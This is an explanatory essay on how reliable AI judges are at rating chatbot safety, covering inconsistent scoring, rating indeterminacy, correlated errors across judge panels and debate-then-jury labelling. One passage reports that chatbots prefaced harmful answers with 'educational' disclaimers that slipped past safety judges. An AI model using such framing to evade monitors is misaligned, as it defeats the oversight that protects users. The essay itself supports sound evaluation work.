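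Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* that repeated disagreement between AI raters can identify policy wording with competing interpretations. A majority vote would label each reply but leave that wording ambiguous.

### A judge that disagrees with itself

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same judge can give the same reply different scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took replies to 5,000 prompts and had 12 judge models score each reply ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score for a reply only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and some others did so only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found low consistency between runs, with ratings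 almost arbitrary in the worst case.

If a judge gives a reply a 4 in 75 per cent of runs and a 3 in the rest, two runs will produce the same score only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Small changes matter because the scores are bunched near the top of the scale. Girrbach and colleagues compared one Llama model's scores for pairs of replies, on a scale from 1 to 5, with GPT-4's preferences. The Llama model gave the reply GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1 per cent of pairs, and gave both replies the same score in 42.5 per cent. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27.1 per cent.

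Scoring each item twice helps to separate noise from different standards, and this is easier with AI judges than with people because a model in a new conversation has no record of what it said before. Suppose Judge P gives a reply a 4 in 60 per cent of runs and a 3 in the rest, while Judge Q gives it a 3 in 60 per cent and a 4 in the rest. If each judge is run once, their scores will differ 52 per cent of the time, but the scores from two runs of P will differ 48 per cent of the time. An evaluator who ran each judge once and got a 4 and a 3 would be wrong to conclude that the judges had very different standards.

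An evaluator can make a judge repeatable by having it always return its most likely score. But then a judge that was almost evenly torn between "safe" and "unsafe" would look as certain as one that gave "safe" a 99 per cent probability. Girrbach and colleagues instead calculate an average from the probabilities that the model assigns to each score. If it assigns 30 per cent to a 3, 50 per cent to a 4 and 20 per cent to a 5, the result is

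0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.9

This method produces fewer ties, and for most of the models tested it picked the preferred reply at least as often as ordinary scoring did. Like any average, it can hide a split, so the probabilities are worth keeping too. If a model gives half its probability to a score of 1 and half to a 5, a person may need to look at the reply.

Averaging a judge's repeated ratings reduces random variation but can't correct the judge's standard. Running ShieldGemma a hundred times would only give a more precise estimate of how rarely it flags fraud.

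### When more than one rating is reasonable

A rater may consider more than one rating reasonable or correct, for example when a reply could count as either harmful or harmless under the instructions. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they argue that the usual way of validating judges can go badly wrong in such cases.

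Most rating forms use *forced choice*, where the rater must pick one answer. The alternative is a *response set*, where the rater selects every answer they consider reasonable. A rater who thinks a reply could count as harmful or harmless would tick both "yes" and "no".

For example, suppose the question is "Is this reply harmful?". Thirty per cent of human raters would accept only "yes", 20 per cent would accept only "no", and 50 per cent would accept both. Raters who accept both say "yes" 80 per cent of the time when they have to choose. Over many runs, Judge P accepts only "yes", only "no" or both in the same proportions as the human raters, but when it accepts both, it says "yes" only 20 per cent of the time. Judge Q never accepts both.

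| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Says "yes" under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Judge P | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Judge Q | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

share who say "yes" = share who accept only "yes" + chance of choosing "yes" when both are acceptable × share who accept both

This is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 for the human raters and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 for Judge P.

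Under the usual method, the gold label is "yes". Judge P counts as wrong because its most frequent answer is "no", while Judge Q matches the humans exactly. Response sets give the opposite result. Eighty per cent of people accept "yes" and 70 per cent accept "no", and Judge P accepts each answer in the same proportion of its runs. Judge Q accepts "no" in only 30 per cent of its runs. Using the usual method therefore means choosing a judge that treats an ambiguous reply as clear over one whose assessments match people's.

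#### Separating views, mistakes and forced choices

The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, divides the variation in ratings into three parts. A rater's stable view is the set of answers that they would consistently accept if they worked carefully. Error is the difference between this set and the one that they actually record, because they may overlook a reasonable answer or accept an unreasonable one. The forced-choice effect is how they pick one answer from the set. In matrix form,

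O = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each stable view, E gives the probability of recording each set given each stable view, and F gives the probability of choosing each answer from each recorded set. O lists the share of each forced-choice answer that the evaluator sees.

In the example, θ is 30, 20 and 50 per cent. Suppose a tenth of the people who would accept both answers overlook the case for "no". The recorded sets become 35 per cent only "yes", 20 per cent only "no" and 45 per cent both, and the forced-choice share for "yes" is 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 71 per cent. Here the mistakes move the result by one percentage point, whereas the difference between how people and Judge P choose moved it by 30.

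An evaluator who sees only the final 70 or 71 per cent can't recover the stable views, even if nobody makes mistakes. The human raters and Judge Q produce the same 70 per cent from quite different views. The researchers prove that the views can be recovered only if the form has an answer for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough, as long as raters always use it when both answers are reasonable.

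The model assumes that all raters have the same chance of making each mistake and the same habits when forced to choose. Real raters won't fit this exactly, since some are more careful than others and some choose the safer answer when in doubt. But the central problem doesn't depend on that assumption, because different habits would make the stable views even harder to recover.

#### How much can the usual method cost?

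In the first version's simulations, collecting three human ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else the researchers varied. With one rating per item, decisions to block or allow differed from those of the whole population of raters in 30 per cent of cases. But when the form had a full set of options, one rating per item led to judges as good as those chosen with three ratings on a form without them.

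Human rater errors affected the choice of judge less than forced-choice effects did, even when raters were wrong 30 per cent of the time. Rater errors make the benchmark worse for all the judges, so they often don't change the ranking. Judges differ in how they answer when forced to choose, which can raise one judge's score and lower another's. Rater errors still distorted estimates of how common harmful outputs were.

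The published version of the paper tests 9 commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. The usual method chose judges that performed as much as 31 per cent worse than those chosen with response sets, but this maximum doesn't show what loss an evaluator should normally expect.

The maximum of 34 per cent in the first version comes from five models that rated online comments for toxicity. The data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often somebody who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". A comment is blocked if at least half would accept "toxic", and the researchers then measured how often each model would make the same decision as the human raters.

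| Assumed chance of also accepting "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 matches human decisions | Mistral Small matches human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual method chose Sonnet on every row. If the true chance is 30 per cent, that choice lowers the rate of matching decisions from 84 to 55 per cent. If the true chance is 20 per cent or lower, Sonnet is the better of the two, so choosing it does not lower the rate.

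The researchers defend 30 per cent as plausible because they obtained 32 per cent from Sonnet's own ratings and 44 per cent from Mistral Small's. But the other three models gave between 4 and 11 per cent, and none of these figures comes from asking the human raters. We would also expect Mistral Small's rise from 6 to 100 per cent if it blocked nearly every comment, since raising the assumed chance makes more comments count as toxic. The figures therefore show that the choice of judge can depend on what people meant by "not toxic", but not that Mistral Small was good at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

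Response sets also need a sensible scoring rule. One option is to count a judge as correct whenever enough people would accept its answer. In the example about the harmful reply, most people accept "yes" and most accept "no", so either answer would be correct. A company could then use a judge that resolved every doubt in the company's favour and still report a perfect score. In the toxicity data, GPT-4o Mini came out best under this kind of rule at an assumed chance of 30 per cent, but it matched human decisions only 64 per cent of the time, while Mistral Small matched them 84 per cent of the time. Comparing the share of people who accept each answer with the share of the judge's runs that accept it would reveal the difference.

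The first version recommends that an evaluator with only forced-choice ratings compare the full distributions of human and AI answers instead of their majority labels. This would show that Judge P says "yes" less often than people do, but not whether P has different views or only a different habit of choosing when both answers seem reasonable.

Response sets could help people too. If Rater A would accept either a 4 or a 2 for a reply and Rater C would accept only a 2, they can record a 2 without either giving anything up. If Rater A accepts only a 4, the disagreement remains, but the panel knows it isn't just the result of a form that made each rater choose a single score.

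### Can an AI judge be a peer?

If an AI judge and a human rater disagree, the human might wonder whether to treat the AI as a peer. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that AI systems already play this role, for example when a scientist discusses a draft with a chatbot as he would with a colleague. But philosophers define many of the relevant ideas in human terms. Most hold that giving testimony requires an intention to communicate, and Bell thinks we should presume, at least for now, that AI systems don't have intentions or other mental states.

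Some philosophers redefine terms such as "epistemic authority" to make them apply to AI. Bell prefers to keep the human definitions and, where the similarities are relevant, reason about AI systems as if they were people giving testimony. We can then ask how reliable an AI is, and when to defer to it, without claiming that it believes what it says.

For questions with a ground truth, equal reliability seems to be enough to make an AI a peer. Elga's definition of a peer requires only that two parties be equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system disagree about 100 scans, and later tests show that each was right on 50 of them. The radiologist should then take the AI's disagreement as seriously as an equally reliable colleague's. It makes no difference whether the AI has beliefs, just as we can rely on a thermometer that has none.

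Without a ground truth, there is no record of who was right. An AI judge's disagreement can still give a rater reason to reread a reply, as a colleague's can, but only to the extent that the judge accurately predicts the verdicts that rater would reach after careful thought.

There seems to be less reason to defer to an AI judge about which standard to use. If scores express attitudes and Bell's presumption is right, the AI's score of 2 expresses at most the attitude of the people who trained it or wrote its instructions. The AI may still produce a good argument for requiring a disclaimer, but people can assess that argument on its merits without deferring to the AI.

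Bell also raises the problem of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. If Rater A says a reply deserves a 4 and then asks a chatbot for its opinion, a 4 from the chatbot is weak support for Rater A's score. The chatbot should rate the reply without seeing anyone else's score.

### Why five AI judges may be worth one and a half

Two runs of the same model are equally likely to be mistaken, so they are peers in Elga's sense. But their agreement adds little evidence, because whatever misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. The reliability of a panel of AI judges depends on how independent their errors are, as well as how accurate each judge is.

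Different models can share errors too, because their developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's outputs. For numerical scores, there is a standard formula for how much this matters. If n judges are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of r, then averaging their scores reduces error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

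With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges are worth | 20 judges are worth | Any number of judges is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding 15 judges does almost nothing if the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.6. Finding one judge whose errors were less like the others' would be much more useful.

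Correlated errors also make unanimity less reassuring. Suppose five judges each assess 80 per cent of replies correctly. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only about one reply in 3,000. Now suppose that 10 per cent of replies fool every judge, and that their errors on the rest are independent. Each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time, but when all five agree, they are wrong about one time in six. Adding more judges could not make the majority right more than 90 per cent of the time.

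*RAG-Safety-Bench* provides some evidence of shared blind spots. Indira Saravanan and Fraser read replies that accurately answered harmful questions but that the safety judges had not flagged, and found many that the judges probably should have. Most of these were about historical events or non-violent crimes. In other cases, the chatbot had described its answer as purely educational. One reply detailed techniques for influencing public opinion after such a disclaimer. A disclaimer that misleads one judge may well mislead others too.

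To measure correlated errors among AI judges, an evaluator needs trustworthy human labels for a sample of replies as well as the judges' verdicts. If there is no ground truth, an "error" can only be a departure from the standard the judges are supposed to apply, so the evaluator has to choose that standard first.

Using judges from different developers should help, but it can also introduce different standards. ShieldGemma disagrees with the other two judges about fraud, but if its policies leave fraud out, the disagreement isn't a useful independent judgement. Ideally, the judges would come from different developers and receive the same written policy.

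### Debate followed by a jury

Some evaluators have AI judges discuss their disagreements. Liu and colleagues did this to label AI-generated images near the boundary of a safety policy. One image shows six puppies in separate transparent compartments in a shopping mall, like products in a vending machine. The bright display looks innocent, but the image might break a rule against exploiting animals.

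Their system labels each image in up to three stages:

1. The classifier that they want to improve rates the image, and so do three AI raters, all independently.
2. If the three raters split, each sees the arguments for both labels and rates the image again.
3. If they still split, three stronger models see the image and the debate, then vote.

The raters and the classifier all agreed on 347 of the 392 images. The raters agreed with each other but not with the classifier on another seven. The remaining 38 went to debate, which ended in unanimous agreement on 27. The last 11 went to the jury, which was unanimous on nine and split two to one on the others. The system keeps the votes with each label, so a reviewer can see which rulings were close.

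This is an efficient way to reserve expensive models for difficult cases, since fewer than 3 per cent of the images reached the jury. But the three raters were separate calls to the same model, so their errors may be highly correlated. The jury also saw the earlier arguments, so it wasn't an independent check. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the labels' accuracy, which they point out would require settled human labels for the images.

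#### Do the models change their verdicts for good reasons?

Some of the 27 agreements after debate could be luck, so they don't show that the arguments persuaded anyone. Suppose each rater randomly labels a borderline image a "violation" three times out of four. Three raters will split 56 per cent of the time. If they then rate the image again without seeing any arguments, they will be unanimous 44 per cent of the time.

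Raters might also follow the majority. Liu and colleagues grouped the arguments by verdict, so if two raters had said "violation" and one had said "compliant", the larger group of arguments could have revealed which verdict had the majority. They cite two other studies, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* and *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, as documenting cases where deliberation preserved errors. So agreement after a debate isn't strong evidence that the models have found the right answer, though those cases don't show that models always conform.

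An evaluator could separate these explanations by varying what the models see before they rate an item again.

| What the model sees | What a change of verdict suggests |
|---|---|
| The same item and nothing else | Random variation |
| The other models' verdicts without their reasons | Conformity |
| Reasons for each verdict, with equal space and no vote count | A response to the reasons |
| Plausible reasons for a verdict known to be wrong | A weakness for bad arguments |

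The evaluator would compare each of the last three rows with the first, since some verdicts will change anyway. The last test needs items with a ground truth. For items without one, the evaluator can only show that a model responds to reasons, and people have to decide whether those reasons are good.

Having raters score new items alone after a discussion can show whether it persuaded them. This doesn't work on most AI judges because they carry nothing from the discussion into a new conversation, so the evaluator has to put the ruling in the model's instructions.

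Liu and colleagues did something similar by storing the labelled images and showing the classifier the four most similar ones whenever it rated a new image. They tested it on 918 images with human labels. With no written policy and no examples, the classifier missed 87.5 per cent of the unsafe images. The policy alone reduced this to 41.3 per cent. Adding examples that the system hadn't selected for disagreement reduced it to 29.7 per cent, and adding disputed ones reduced it to 24.5 per cent.

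Writing down the standard therefore helped more than adding the examples. The figures may exaggerate both effects, because the researchers chose images that an older model had misjudged without a policy, and 872 of the 918 were unsafe. A classifier that became stricter would do well on such a set. With the policy and the disputed examples, the tested classifier still flagged about 20 of the 46 safe images, slightly more than with the policy alone.

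#### Checking the cases on which the judges agree

A system that sends only disagreements to stronger judges won't catch the mistakes that all its judges share. Agreement between AI judges also doesn't show that people would find a case clear. Liu and colleagues had two trained experts label 100 images that the system had selected because of disagreement and 100 that it hadn't. The experts disagreed about 24 images in the first group and 17 in the second. The difference is small enough to be chance, but 17 is a lot for images that weren't selected for disagreement.

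People should check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones, and rate each item before seeing the AI judges' verdicts. If they check 50 unanimous verdicts and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of the unanimous verdicts are wrong by the standard they applied. If they find several mistakes, adding more judges of the same kind is unlikely to help.
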